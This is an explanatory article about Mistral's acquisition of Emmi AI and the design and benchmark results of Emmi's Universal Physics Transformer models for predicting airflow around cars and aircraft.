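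Even if Emmi had stayed independent, though, it might not have remained in Austrian hands. One of its main investors, Serena, is a Paris firm. Holle expected American investors to lead most of the large rounds then in preparation, so Emmi's next round could well have brought in American owners. Emmi could also have been sold to an American company, as Ona was to OpenAI.

*Mistral AI is taking over Emmi AI*, from Austria's trade promotion agency, Advantage Austria, calls the deal a substantial investment in Europe's independence from American AI. This is partly right, since Mistral develops its models in Europe and European public money supports the company. But the investors that W.Media lists for the September round also include the American companies Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and Salesforce Ventures, as well as funds that BlackRock manages. The sizes of their stakes are not public.

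On 22 July the economy minister, Wolfgang Hattmannsdorfer, visited Emmi in Linz to promote an industrial strategy meant to return Austria to the ten leading industrial nations. The ministry's press release, *Hattmannsdorfer und Pröll* (APA-OTS, 2026), quotes him as saying that the technologies of the future should be developed in Austria and conquer world markets from there. He praised Mistral for relying on Austrian research and strengthening it. The release does not mention that Mistral had bought Emmi. It also quotes Brandstetter as saying it was crucial that deep-tech companies find the right conditions and financing in their growth phase too.

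## How Emmi's models work

The technology Mistral bought comes from three network designs, each a revision of the one before. The Universal Physics Transformer (UPT) appeared in February 2024, before Emmi existed. GP-UPT, the "geometry-preserving" version, followed in February 2025, and the Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer (AB-UPT) in June 2025. All three take in a shape as a cloud of points and do most of their computation on a much smaller set. They can then predict the pressure or velocity at any position the user chooses.

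Mistral's *Physics AI research that’s shaping the industry* (2026) lists AB-UPT under 23 February 2025, but the paper Emmi first posted that month described GP-UPT. The team later replaced the text with a paper on AB-UPT and kept the same archive entry. The AB-UPT paper also appeared in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research, according to Emmi AI's *AB-UPT Sets New Benchmarks Across Major CFD Datasets* (2025).

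### UPT: condensing the points

*Universal Physics Transformers* (Alkin, Fürst and colleagues, 2024) proposed one network design, UPT, for both particle and mesh simulations. Before that, researchers mostly used graph networks for particles and grid-based networks for meshes. UPT accepts a plain list of points, because a particle and the centre of a mesh cell are both points with a position and some values. It also doesn't need a regular grid, which requires a lot of computation in three dimensions.

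In this example, the input is a car whose surface mesh has 50,000 points. The sizes below are from Alkin and colleagues' work on flow through a pipe, where the meshes had 29,000 to 59,000 points.

UPT first turns each point's coordinates into a longer vector that the later layers can process. It then picks 2,048 of the points at random as supernodes. For each supernode, a small network computes a message from every point within a fixed radius, and these messages are combined into a single vector. A supernode at the edge of the windscreen, for example, represents the curve of the glass and the pillar beside it. Messages go only to supernodes, which reduces the computation needed for this step.

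Choosing supernodes at random from the mesh points puts more of them where engineers expect complicated flow, because engineers make the mesh finer there. If the mirrors have a tenth of the mesh points, they get about 205 of the 2,048 supernodes, even if they make up only a hundredth of the car's surface.

The supernodes then exchange information through attention. Each layer computes about 4.2 million attention scores, compared with 2.5 billion if it used all 50,000 points. A cross-attention layer reduces the 2,048 supernodes to 512 latent tokens. Its queries are 512 vectors learned in training, and its keys and values come from the supernodes. Unlike a supernode, a latent token doesn't correspond to one place on the car, and the number of latent tokens stays at 512 however fine the mesh is.

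To predict the pressure at a point, the decoder turns the point's coordinates into a query and applies cross-attention to the 512 tokens. A final layer converts the result into a pressure. Each point is predicted independently, so a user can request ten values or ten million without changing the prediction at any given point. Alkin and colleagues trained the network on 16,000 random output positions per example and found that it also worked with very different numbers of input and output points without retraining.

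For flows that change over time, UPT has a third part between the encoder and decoder, called the approximator. This transformer maps the tokens at one moment to the tokens a step later, and the user can apply it repeatedly without decoding in between. This only works if the tokens stay meaningful from step to step. Two additional training losses help with that, one for recovering the input from the tokens and one for recovering the tokens from the output, but they make training slower. In the pipe test, a whole simulation took 0.3 seconds this way, against 2.0 seconds with decoding and encoding at every step, and accuracy was about equal. A model for a car's time-averaged flow doesn't need the approximator or the additional losses because there is no next time step to predict.

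The network converts boundary conditions, such as the speed of the incoming air, into factors that rescale and shift the vectors inside each block. The air speed in DrivAerML is always the same, so a model trained only on that dataset doesn't need it as an input, but has no basis for predictions at other speeds.

UPT's main weakness was its decoder, a single layer of cross-attention. Nearly all the computation went into encoding, and little went into turning a position into a prediction. Emmi's researchers later tested UPT on AhmedML, a dataset of simulations of a simplified, box-like car. Its relative L2 error for vorticity, the local spin of the air, was 37%, but fell to 15% when they gave the decoder as many weights as the encoder.

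### GP-UPT: a separate encoder for the shape

UPT's encoder processes all the data at the input points, so a moving flow and the shape around it go through the same layers. This makes sense when the current state of the flow is the input, but a car designer has only a shape and needs the network to predict the flow. Bleeker and colleagues therefore designed GP-UPT so that its encoder handles only the shape. Another part of the network predicts the flow from the encoded shape and the positions where the user wants values.

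The separation matters because the two kinds of points come from different places. The triangles in a design file follow the car's shape, so a flat door may have a few large ones and a small badge may have hundreds. A simulation mesh also depends on the expected flow. A network that needs this mesh as input saves only the solver run, because someone still has to make a mesh for every new car. The network may also come to rely on patterns specific to one meshing program, and then give a different prediction for the same car when the mesh changes.

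Because the model encodes the geometry separately from predicting the output, the geometry can come from any source that yields points on the surface, and the output can have any resolution. Either part can also handle more points without the other having to. To compute the drag of a DrivAerML car, Emmi predicts pressure and friction at all 8.8 million surface cells, but the encoder needs far fewer points. In later tests on AB-UPT, Emmi's researchers found no benefit from giving the encoder 128,000 points instead of 64,000.

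GP-UPT was Emmi's published design for only four months. AB-UPT kept the separate geometry encoder and changed how the network predicts the flow.

### AB-UPT: three branches

Since a larger decoder had helped so much, Emmi's researchers tried removing the encoder and letting all points attend to one another, as in an ordinary transformer. This cut the vorticity error on AhmedML further, from 15% to 7%. But a prediction for the full mesh took 163 seconds instead of 1.4, and each point's result depended on which other points were present. The researchers built AB-UPT to keep the accuracy while recovering the speed and the ability to choose output points freely.

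AB-UPT has three branches, one each for the car's geometry, its surface and the volume of air around it. The idea of branches came partly from NeuralDEM, the group's model of particle flows from November 2024. In Emmi's standard setup for DrivAerML, the network processes a car as follows.

The geometry branch takes about 64,000 points on the bodywork and pools them into 16,384 supernodes, which then exchange information in a single transformer block. Pooling uses each neighbour's position relative to the supernode, so the network can learn to recognise a sharp edge anywhere on the car. The network adds the supernode's own position afterwards. Each supernode pools the points within a fixed radius rather than a fixed number of neighbours, because denser sampling would otherwise shrink the area it covers.

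The surface branch starts with 16,384 points on the bodywork and the volume branch with 16,384 in the air. Each branch has its own small input network, which lets the model distinguish a point on the bonnet from one just above it. Both sets of points then receive information from the geometry supernodes through cross-attention, but only once, in the first block. The code allows more such blocks, according to Emmi AI's documentation, but repeating the step brought no improvement in the team's own tests.

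The next four blocks alternate between attention within each branch and attention across branches. In a cross-branch block, queries from the surface points attend to keys and values from the volume points, and vice versa. The pressure on the rear window can therefore depend on the air swirling behind it. The two branches share weights in these four blocks. In the last seven blocks, the branches have separate weights and no longer exchange information, so each can specialise in its own quantities.

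A final linear layer converts each point's vector into physical values. On the surface, these are the pressure and the three components of the wall shear stress, the friction of the air on the bodywork. In the volume, they are the pressure and the three components each of velocity and vorticity. Emmi then calculates the drag from the predicted pressure and friction, as one would with a solver's results.

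All the attention blocks also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the point's coordinates. Only the difference between the angles affects their dot product, so the attention score reflects how far apart the points are and in which direction.

Splitting surface from volume also saves computation. Attention among 32,768 points takes about 1.07 billion scores, and attention within two sets of 16,384 takes half as many. The split alone made the surface predictions slightly less accurate, but the researchers restored the accuracy by adding the separate final blocks and the exchange between the branches.

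Other researchers have built models with only some of the branches. *Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning* (2026) keeps only geometry and surface, so it doesn't need the surface–volume exchange. *Distance-Aware Attention and Wall-Distance Expert Routing for Transformer-Based 3D Flow Prediction* (2026) keeps surface and volume but omits the geometry branch. This is a fairly small change because the surface points also trace the car's outline. When Emmi's researchers removed the geometry branch, the test loss rose by only about 3.5%.

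### Anchors and the cost of attention

The 16,384 points in each of the surface and volume branches are the anchors that AB-UPT is partly named after. Anchors attend to one another in the usual way. Every other point, which Emmi calls a query point, attends only to anchors. All points have queries, but only anchors have keys and values, so information flows from anchors to query points but not back.

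With N points in total, of which M are anchors, the number of pairs that one attention layer has to compare is

M² + (N − M) × M = N × M

The anchors form M² pairs with each other, and the remaining pairs link every other point to each anchor. Full attention needs N² pairs, so using anchors reduces the number by a factor of N/M.

*CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025), an independent comparison of models on the DrivAerNet++ car dataset, gives realistic sizes. Its full-resolution surface meshes have 455,000 points on average, and its version of AB-UPT uses 512 anchors. Full attention would compare 455,000², or about 2.1 × 10¹¹, pairs. Comparing each point only with the anchors takes 455,000 × 512, or about 2.3 × 10⁸, pairs, which is about 890 times fewer. The reduction is smaller in Emmi's own setup for DrivAerML because it uses many more anchors.

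| One attention layer, surface only | DrivAerNet++ | DrivAerML |
|---|---|---|
| Surface points | 455,000 | 8.8 million |
| Anchors | 512 | 16,384 |
| Pairs with full attention | 2.1 × 10¹¹ | 7.7 × 10¹³ |
| Pairs with anchors | 2.3 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Reduction | about 890 times | about 540 times |

The run time falls less than the number of pairs does, because the network's other layers still process every point. On AhmedML, replacing full attention with anchors cut the time for a whole mesh from 163 seconds to 2.6.

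Memory doesn't limit the size of the output either. Query points don't interact with each other, so the program can process them in batches of any size and join the results. The anchors stay the same for every batch, so the program can store their keys and values after the first batch and reuse them.

The anchors reduce computation most during training. Emmi usually trains on the anchors alone, without query points, so each step uses 16,384 of the car's 8.8 million surface points and 16,384 of the about 140 million volume cells that Emmi's researchers count. The network gets a new random selection each time it trains on the same car, which makes it harder to memorise the few hundred cars in the training set. *Distance-Aware Attention and Wall-Distance Expert Routing for Transformer-Based 3D Flow Prediction* credits the anchors with making it practical to train on full-resolution car meshes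 with a single graphics processor. *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (2025), a report from Emmi, applies the same approach to sport utility vehicles and aircraft.

### What the anchors may miss

Only the anchors exchange information about the flow, and they are sparse. Emmi's DrivAerML setup has about one surface anchor per 540 surface cells and one volume anchor per 8,600 cells of air. A narrow vortex from the edge of a mirror could pass between the anchors. A query point inside the vortex can use information from the anchors around it and the encoded shape of the mirror, but not from other query points in the same vortex. The predicted value at that point then depends heavily on what the network learned from similar mirrors in training, which is a problem if the new mirror is unusual.

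On average, the network seems to lose little accuracy at query points. On DrivAerML, Emmi's researchers found the error only 0.4% higher there than at anchors, although the network had trained on anchors alone. To test whether the network merely interpolates between anchors, they also estimated each value on AhmedML from the three nearest anchors. The mean squared error was 2.5 times the network's for surface pressure and 14 times for vorticity, so the query points evidently get much more from the anchors than a local average.

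These are averages over whole cars, though. A useless prediction for a vortex that fills a few thousand of 140 million cells would barely change them. A better test would measure the error in small regions known for fine structures, such as the wakes of the mirrors and wheels.

More anchors help up to a point. Doubling them from about 4,000 to 8,000 lowered the test loss on DrivAerML by 8%, but going from 32,000 to 64,000 lowered it by only 2%. With 131,000 anchors, the error on the training cars kept falling while the error on new cars rose. Emmi's researchers take this as a sign that about 65,000 anchors are enough to capture the flow in this dataset. It may also mean that 400 training cars are too few to teach the network finer detail, and that more anchors would help with a larger dataset. Adding anchors would require much more computation, because doubling them quadruples the number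 of pairs among them, and training usually involves only those pairs.

The program's random choice of anchors can also make two predictions for the same car differ slightly, which is partly why Emmi averaged ten evaluation runs. An engineer testing whether a new spoiler cuts drag by one or two counts should first check that predictions vary by less than that from one draw of anchors to the next.

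*Distance-Aware Attention and Wall-Distance Expert Routing for Transformer-Based 3D Flow Prediction* proposes making the cross-attention from query points to anchors take distance into account. It describes this cross-attention as the step that determines which part of the compressed representation a point uses.

### Predictions without a simulation mesh

Emmi's website advertises AB-UPT, the model of Bleeker and colleagues, as simulating directly from computer-aided design files "without costly re-meshing". This is true of one version but not of the standard one. *SMART* (2026), a paper that introduces a competing model, points out that AB-UPT normally takes its anchors from the simulation mesh and therefore needs that mesh as an input.

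The mesh also gives the network some information about where the flow is difficult, even though the geometry encoder is independent of the mesh, because a random draw places many anchors where the mesh is fine.

For the mesh-free version, Emmi's researchers take the surface anchors from the CAD geometry and spread the volume anchors evenly through the surrounding space. The solver computed no values at these positions to compare the network's output with, so training adds query points from the simulation mesh and calculates the loss only at those points. The network still learns to represent the flow at the anchors, because its predictions at the query points depend on them. Making the training data still requires meshing and simulating each car, but predicting the flow around a new car requires neither.

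Removing the mesh increases the error much more for some quantities than for others. On DrivAerML, the error for surface pressure rose only from 3.8% to 4.1%, but the error for vorticity more than doubled, from 35% to 77%, probably because evenly spread anchors leave few points in the thin regions where the air spins fastest. The mesh-free version therefore looks promising for drag, which depends only on the surface, but much less so for studying the structure of the wake. A conventional solver would do far worse with such a coarse, even arrangement of points and would probably fail to reach a solution.

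Working from surface points could also reduce the repair work engineers do on design files, because a small gap in the bodywork stops a solver but hardly changes a cloud of points. Clean research datasets can't be used to test whether the predictions stay accurate on very messy files.

### Vorticity without divergence

AB-UPT can also build one mathematical property of the flow into its predictions. It concerns vorticity, which measures how fast and around which axis the air spins at a point. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the components of the velocity u along the axes x, y and z. The vorticity ω is the curl of the velocity:

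ω = ∇ × u = (∂u₃/∂y − ∂u₂/∂z, ∂u₁/∂z − ∂u₃/∂x, ∂u₂/∂x − ∂u₁/∂y)

For example, air that turns like a solid disc at 5 radians per second around the z axis has velocity (−5y, 5x, 0). Its vorticity is (0, 0, 10), which points along the axis and equals twice the rate of turning.

The divergence of a vector field F measures how much more of it leaves a small region than enters:

∇·F = ∂F₁/∂x + ∂F₂/∂y + ∂F₃/∂z

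A field is divergence-free if this is zero everywhere. The vorticity always is, as one can see by inserting its three components:

∇·ω = ∂²u₃/∂x∂y − ∂²u₂/∂x∂z + ∂²u₁/∂y∂z − ∂²u₃/∂y∂x + ∂²u₂/∂z∂x − ∂²u₁/∂z∂y = 0

For a smooth field, the order of the two derivatives makes no difference, so the first term cancels the fourth, the second cancels the fifth, and the third cancels the sixth. Physically, this means that a vortex line, which follows the axis of spin from point to point, cannot start or stop in the middle of the air. It has to close into a ring or run to the edge of the region.

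The standard AB-UPT ignores this. It predicts the vorticity as three separate numbers per point, and nothing makes them fit together, or fit the predicted velocity. In the alternative version, the network predicts only the velocity, and the program computes the vorticity as its curl. It estimates each derivative by shifting the point a small distance δ along an axis in both directions:

∂uᵢ/∂x ≈ (uᵢ(x + δ) − uᵢ(x − δ)) / 2δ

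With three axes, this takes six more velocity predictions per point. The six second-derivative terms still cancel if one also measures the divergence with such differences and the same δ, because the order of the shifts doesn't matter either.

This construction relies on the anchors. A query point affects no other point, so the program can move it while everything else stays fixed, and the network behaves like a formula for the velocity at any position. In an ordinary transformer, moving one point would change the predictions at all the others, so the derivative would have no clear meaning.

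Emmi's researchers trained this version in two stages, first without vorticity and then with it. On DrivAerML, the model that predicted vorticity directly had a mean absolute divergence of 587 per metre per second. The new version reduced this to zero, making its predictions more consistent, but its errors in pressure, velocity and vorticity were roughly the same.

### Which laws the design enforces

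A divergence-free vorticity does not guarantee that the predicted flow conserves mass. Vorticity is the curl of velocity, and the curl of any smooth velocity field is divergence-free, even if the velocity itself is physically impossible. For example, the velocity field (x, 0, 0) describes air that speeds up along the x axis with no inflow from the sides. Its vorticity is zero and therefore divergence-free, but the divergence of the velocity is 1, so air of constant density would have to be created at every point.

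AB-UPT learns to imitate the solver's results, without the Navier-Stokes equations in its layers or its usual loss function. Its predictions satisfy the equations approximately, depending on how closely the solver's results satisfy them and how well the network imitates those results.

| Physical rule | How AB-UPT handles it |
|---|---|
| Vorticity is the curl of velocity and has no divergence | Enforced in the special version, learned in the standard one |
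| Mass conservation (∇·u = 0) | Learned from data |
| Balance of forces on the air (Navier-Stokes) | Learned from data |
| Air at rest on a stationary surface | Learned from data |
| A mirror-image car has a mirror-image flow | Learned from data |
| Drag is the sum of pressure and friction forces | Calculated from the predictions with the usual formula |

The version of AB-UPT that Elrefaie and colleagues tested predicts only surface pressure. A model like this can't include any of the rules for the air around the car, because those rules constrain velocity and vorticity, which it doesn't predict.

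The same mathematics could in principle guarantee mass conservation. If the network predicted another vector field and the program computed the velocity as its curl, the velocity would have no divergence, by the argument above. Vorticity would then require second derivatives, which take more evaluations and amplify small errors. Emmi's published design doesn't compute velocity this way. Users can still check how well a prediction conserves mass, because the shifted points used to compute the curl of the velocity also give its divergence.

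## Emmi's own tests on cars and aircraft

Emmi's researchers published four sets of airflow experiments in 2025. In each, they compared a network's predictions with the solver's results for cases the network had not trained on, usually designs similar to those in its training data.

| Dataset | Object | Simulations | Air speed | Solver method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivAerML | Car | 484 with results | 140 km/h | Hybrid of RANS and LES |
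| SHIFT-SUV | Sport utility vehicle | About 2,000 used | 108 km/h | Hybrid of RANS and LES |
| SHIFT-Wing | Aircraft body with wings | 1,698 | 50% or 85% of the speed of sound | RANS |
| Emmi-Wing | Single wing | About 30,000 | Close to the speed of sound | RANS |

### Cheap simulations first, expensive ones second

The earliest experiments, from February 2025, tested GP-UPT on DrivAerML and on DrivAerNet, the RANS-based predecessor of DrivAerNet++. Bleeker and colleagues used the model to predict drag and lift, and it returned values for all 8.8 million surface cells of a DrivAerML car within seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). They also predicted air velocity on meshes of 20 million cells, about a seventh as many as in a DrivAerML mesh.

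Their result on reducing training data may matter more to manufacturers. The researchers first trained the network on RANS simulations, which take relatively little computing, and then on more accurate ones that take much more. According to the paper's original abstract, which JKU's research catalogue lists under the later title *Ab-upt*, this network needed less than half of the more accurate simulations to match one trained only on them. This probably works because RANS gets much of the flow roughly right, so the network can learn from it how air generally moves around a car and needs the more accurate simulations mostly to learn where RANS is wrong.

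*AB-UPT* (Alkin, Bleeker and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a simulation like those in DrivAerML costs about $2,000. If the result held for a training set of 400 cars, a manufacturer could leave out more than 200 runs and save over $400,000, minus the cost of the cheap simulations. Ashton and colleagues doubted that mixing two such datasets would help, because their drag values disagree. The order of training probably matters, since a network that trains on one dataset after the other only has to match the expensive solver in the end. The experiment doesn't show that simulations of one vehicle help with another, because both datasets use the DrivAer.

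### AB-UPT on DrivAerML

To test AB-UPT, Alkin and colleagues randomly split the cars in DrivAerML into 400 for training, 34 for validation and 50 for testing. They trained AB-UPT and eight other network designs on the same cars, five times each from different random starting points, and reported the median. The table gives the relative L2 errors in per cent for AB-UPT and the four designs that came closest to it.

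| Network | Surface pressure | Surface friction | Air velocity | Vorticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT | 3.82 | 7.29 | 5.93 | 35.1 |
| Plain transformer | 4.35 | 8.26 | 6.21 | 47.9 |
| OFormer | 4.48 | 8.92 | 6.64 | 60.4 |
| Transolver | 4.81 | 8.95 | 6.78 | 38.4 |
| UPT with a larger decoder | 7.44 | 12.93 | 8.74 | 90.2 |

OFormer and Transolver are transformers with forms of attention that need less compute. AB-UPT had the lowest error for every quantity and also came first on two smaller car datasets, AhmedML and ShapeNet-Car. Its lead over the plain transformer is modest, at 12% for surface pressure and less than 5% for velocity. Its greater advantage is that it predicts a full mesh far faster.

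Vorticity is clearly the weak point. Its relative L2 error of 35% is much higher than the other errors, but well below the 100% that a network would get by predicting zero everywhere. PointNet, one of the older designs, had an error of about 880%. The networks learned the logarithm of the vorticity, which may explain such extreme values, because a moderate error in the logarithm becomes huge when the program converts the logarithm back to vorticity.

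AB-UPT's vorticity errors also seem to come largely from a small part of the flow. The relative L1 error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. It does not square the errors as the L2 error does, so a few very large ones affect it less. In a later experiment, in which the network learned vorticity in a second stage of training, the L2 error for vorticity was 33% but the L1 error was only 16%. For velocity, the two were almost equal, at 5.6% and 5.5%.

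The researchers calculated the errors in the surrounding air from a random sample of about 9 million of the roughly 140 million cells, which is plenty for an average. But the average weights every cell equally, and most cells are near the car, so it is a poor measure of the errors further away.

Training the network took about seven hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, with 500 passes through the 400 cars, and used 4 GB of the GPU's memory. The researchers estimated that the simulations had cost about $1 million. More training cars lowered the error on new cars, while larger networks helped only until they began to memorise the training set. Better results on this problem therefore depend more on running additional simulations than on adding GPUs.

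### Whether the comparison was fair

Developers who compare their own model with others have an incentive to tune their own more carefully. To guard against this, Alkin and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for most of the other designs and repeated an experiment from Transolver's original paper with its original settings. Their Transolver had a median pressure error of 7.2%, slightly lower than the 7.45% its developers had published, so it is unlikely that they handicapped that model.

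No code was public for Transolver++, the successor to Transolver, so Emmi's researchers wrote their own version. It did worse than the older Transolver, and they left it out of the comparison. That was reasonable, but the tests don't show whether AB-UPT beats the developers' own version of Transolver++.

A second problem is that the researchers judged some variants of AB-UPT by their loss on test cars. Choosing a design this way can fit it slightly to those cars. The effect is probably small, because many of the variants differed by less than 1% and AB-UPT also led on datasets the team tried later.

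A random split also makes results from different papers hard to compare. *Transolver-3* (2026), which presents a later competing model, also used 400 DrivAerML cars for training and 50 for testing, but made its own random split. With only 50 test cars, a few difficult shapes could change the ranking of two models with similar errors.

To compare AB-UPT with Nvidia's DoMINO model, Emmi's researchers divided the data into training and test cars as DoMINO's paper had. A fifth of the test cars had drag forces outside the training range. AB-UPT's median surface pressure error was 3.8%, compared with the 15% that DoMINO's developers had reported. AB-UPT did about as well as on the random division, so somewhat unusual drag values evidently didn't reduce its accuracy much. The test cars were still variants of the DrivAer, though.

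### What a high drag correlation means

Alkin and colleagues calculated drag and lift for the test cars from the predicted pressure and friction, and described the accuracy as "near-perfect". They measured it with R², the coefficient of determination:

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted − true)² / Σ(true − mean)²

The denominator measures how much the true values differ from car to car. R² is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average.

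The typical error is therefore the standard deviation of the true values multiplied by √(1 − R²). If the drag coefficients in a dataset have a standard deviation of 20 counts, an R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of 2 counts, about the limit of what manufacturers accept. If an engineer used the same model to compare several mirrors whose drag varied by only 2 counts, the error would be as large as the differences, and R² would fall to about 0. A high R² over very different cars does not show that a model can rank small changes to one car.

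A model's drag predictions can also correlate highly with the true values even when its local errors are large, because drag is a sum in which errors of opposite sign cancel. Suppose the true friction on four equal patches of bodywork is 2, 4, 4 and 6 pascals, and a model predicts 3, 3, 5 and 5. Both sets add up to 16, so the total force is exactly right, but the prediction for each patch is off by 1 pascal and the relative L2 error is 24%.

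Errors in the surrounding air don't enter the calculation at all, so AB-UPT can predict drag well despite its 35% error for vorticity.

### Sport utility vehicles

In October 2025, Emmi tested AB-UPT on two datasets from Luminary Cloud, an American company that runs simulations on GPUs. The first, SHIFT-SUV, has about 4,000 simulations of the AeroSUV, a generic research car. Luminary varied ten dimensions, including the ride height, windscreen angle and rear overhang length, and chose the ranges with Honda. The wheels, tyres and suspension are the same in every simulation.

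Emmi's researchers randomly split the roughly 2,000 full-size cars, half estates and half fastbacks, into 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. They had designed AB-UPT before they worked with these data, which makes this a cleaner test than DrivAerML. AB-UPT's mean error in surface pressure was 7.4 pascals, compared with 7.7 for a plain transformer and about 8.0 for Transolver. A larger version of AB-UPT reduced the error to 6.5 pascals but took 22 hours to train instead of 13.5.

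DoMINO had an error of about 43 pascals. Emmi's researchers ran it with the settings from its original paper, and part of the gap may come from those settings not suiting these data.

*AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* also gives the larger model's relative L2 error for surface pressure as 0.014%. This figure is not comparable with the 3.8% on DrivAerML. The mean error of 6.5 pascals corresponds to a relative L1 error of 0.0064%, so the true pressure must have averaged about 101,000 pascals. That is normal atmospheric pressure, which acts on every side of the car and causes no drag. It is more meaningful to compare the error with ½ρv², the pressure rise when moving air comes to a stop. At 108 km/h this is about 540 pascals, and 6.5 pascals is 1.2% of that.

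After the same number of steps, a network trained on both estates and fastbacks had a pressure error about 10% lower for estates than one trained on estates alone, and 8% lower for fastbacks. What a network learns apparently carries over between similar bodies. However, with this setup, training became unstable when the researchers added quarter-size models of the same cars.

The model can predict lift poorly even for cars from its own dataset. The air pushed most of the estate cars down with a force of more than 200 newtons. A few test cars had much less downforce, or even lift of up to 100 newtons, and the errors for these cars were larger. The researchers attribute this to the small number of such cars in the training set. An average over all test cars hides these larger errors, although engineers often most want to check unusual designs.

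### What shock waves add

Aircraft are harder to simulate because they fly close to the speed of sound. At Mach 0.85, or 85% of the speed of sound, the air speeds up over the top of the wing and exceeds Mach 1 there. It usually slows down again through a shock wave, where pressure and density jump across a layer much thinner than a mesh cell. Engineers call this mixture of subsonic and supersonic flow transonic.

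Shocks make the airflow harder for the solver to simulate and for the network to predict. The density of the air is no longer constant, so the solver needs more equations than for a car. The shock's position is also sensitive to the wing's shape, its speed and its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack). The network has to predict a sudden jump in pressure at the right place, whereas the pressure over most of a car changes gradually.

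A small mistake in a shock's position can cause a large error in a narrow strip. Suppose the pressure jumps by 5,000 pascals across a shock on a wing 5 metres from front to back, and a network places the jump 1 centimetre too far back. The prediction is wrong over only 0.2% of that distance, and the mean error is just 10 pascals. But the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, is about 224 pascals. Zafar (2026) warns in *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations* that overall error figures can hide such local errors in shocks, in the layer of air next to the surface and in separated wakes.

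SHIFT-Wing allows a direct comparison of flow with and without shocks. It contains simulations of variants of NASA's Common Research Model, a generic airliner, with 1,138 at Mach 0.5 and 560 at Mach 0.85. Luminary varied seven dimensions of the wing and body and set angles of attack between 0° and 4°. Emmi's researchers trained a separate network for each speed. The table gives the networks' errors for pressure in the surrounding air.

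| Error in air pressure | Mach 0.5 | Mach 0.85 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 6.5 Pa | 28.1 Pa | 4.4 times |
| Relative L1 error | 0.027% | 0.125% | 4.6 times |
| Relative L2 error | 0.072% | 0.651% | 9.0 times |

These percentages again seem to include the background pressure, so only the increase is informative. Some increase is expected, because the pressure differences around an aircraft grow roughly with the square of its speed, here by a factor of 2.9, and the network for the higher speed had half as many training cases. But the L2 error rose about twice as much as the L1 error, which suggests a few large errors rather than slightly worse predictions everywhere. Misplaced or blurred shocks are the most likely cause.

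The researchers also trained one network on both speeds. It did about as well as the separate networks did after half their training, so data from one speed apparently neither helped nor did much harm at the other. Because the dataset has no simulations between the two speeds, a good result at both does not show that a network could predict the flow at, for example, Mach 0.7.

### Nearly perfect forces, imperfect friction

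The predictions of lift and drag on the aircraft were much more accurate than those of local values such as surface friction. R² for lift and drag rounded to 1.0 at both speeds, and no test aircraft had an error above 2% in either force. The relative L2 error for surface friction was 18% to 19%.

The friction error hardly depended on the model. AB-UPT, the plain transformer and Transolver were within 2% of one another at both speeds, and doubling AB-UPT's training time barely changed its result. At Mach 0.5, DoMINO had a slightly lower friction error than AB-UPT, though its pressure errors were many times larger. Since such different networks reached the same limit, the cause may be in the data. For example, the solver's friction values might depend on details of its mesh that the networks cannot learn.

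Lift was also fairly easy to learn. At Mach 0.85, a network trained on 56 simulations instead of 448 still predicted it with high accuracy, though errors grew steadily as the researchers removed data. Luminary's own SHIFT-Wing model, trained on more than 4,000 similar simulations, predicts drag coefficients to within 2%, according to the magazine Flying.

Predicting pressure along the wing is a stricter test than predicting total force. The researchers plotted the pressure along three cuts through the wing: near the body, halfway out and near the tip. Even for the test aircraft with the worst results, at Mach 0.85, the predicted pressures matched the solver's well in two of the three cuts.

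The best figures depend on an input that engineers normally wouldn't have. Luminary's solver repeatedly refines its mesh wherever the flow changes sharply, so the points of the finished mesh strongly indicate to the network where the shocks are. When Emmi's researchers instead gave the trained network evenly spaced points from the aircraft's design, its force predictions became much worse, even though the shape was the same.

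The mesh-free version of AB-UPT, which trains with evenly spaced input points, again predicted forces accurately and took 0.6 seconds per aircraft. This result is more relevant to designers because they need a prediction before anyone has run the solver and refined a mesh.

### Thirty thousand wings

SHIFT-Wing has few simulations for the number of features it varies, so Emmi made a larger dataset. It contains about 30,000 simulations of a single transonic wing, each with a different combination of wing shape and flow conditions. Emmi presented the dataset at a machine learning workshop in December 2025 and released it publicly. Emmi's *NeuralWing* demo page lists four variable features of the wing and two of the incoming air.

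Arranged in a regular grid, Emmi's simulations would cover between five and six values for each of the six features, while the 560 SHIFT-Wing cases at Mach 0.85 would cover only about two values for each of eight. Emmi's dataset therefore covers a simpler shape much more densely. It also relies on steady RANS simulations, which can't represent a shock that moves back and forth, as it does when a wing begins to shake near the limits of its speed range.

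Emmi's descriptions of the dataset disagree on some details. *Going with the Speed of Sound*, a workshop abstract by Cotteleer, Kurle and colleagues, lists five variable wing features instead of four and gives the turbulence model as k-ω SST. *Emmi-Wing Dataset*, Emmi AI's description accompanying the data, gives it as Spalart-Allmaras. The accompanying description is more likely to be right about the released files, but anyone who combines them with other simulations should check the turbulence model, because different models can place the shock differently.

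The main experiment tested how well surrogates work on wings and flow conditions unlike those in training. In *Going with the Speed of Sound*, Paischer, Cotteleer and colleagues (2025) compared several models, including Transolver, and reported that AB-UPT performed strongly. They looked in particular at the Pareto front of drag and lift. A wing is on this front if no other wing in the comparison has more lift without also having more drag. AB-UPT produced physically plausible fronts even for wing configurations that were not in its training data.

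This is better evidence for design work than a random test set, because designers look for new shapes. But "physically consistent" is a weaker claim than "accurate". A predicted front can have the right shape even if every point on it is off by a few drag counts or two neighbouring wings are in the wrong order. The unseen wings also varied only in the same small set of features, so the result does not cover a wing with an engine or an extended flap.

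In *SuperWing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested models on designs further from the training data. They trained two transformer models on their dataset of 28,856 simulations of 4,239 transonic wings. Without further training, they then tested the models on the wings of NASA's Common Research Model and another standard aircraft, the DLR-F6. They report strong results on these more complex wings, and an average error of 2.5 drag counts on wings held out from their own dataset. AB-UPT has not had the same test, so the two sets of results don't show which model works better on new designs.

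*Ground-Wing* (2026), an outside test of AB-UPT on wings close to the ground, found that its average errors for lift and drag were below 1%, the lowest of six models. The models were less accurate beyond the training range.

### New kinds of vehicle and the wind tunnel

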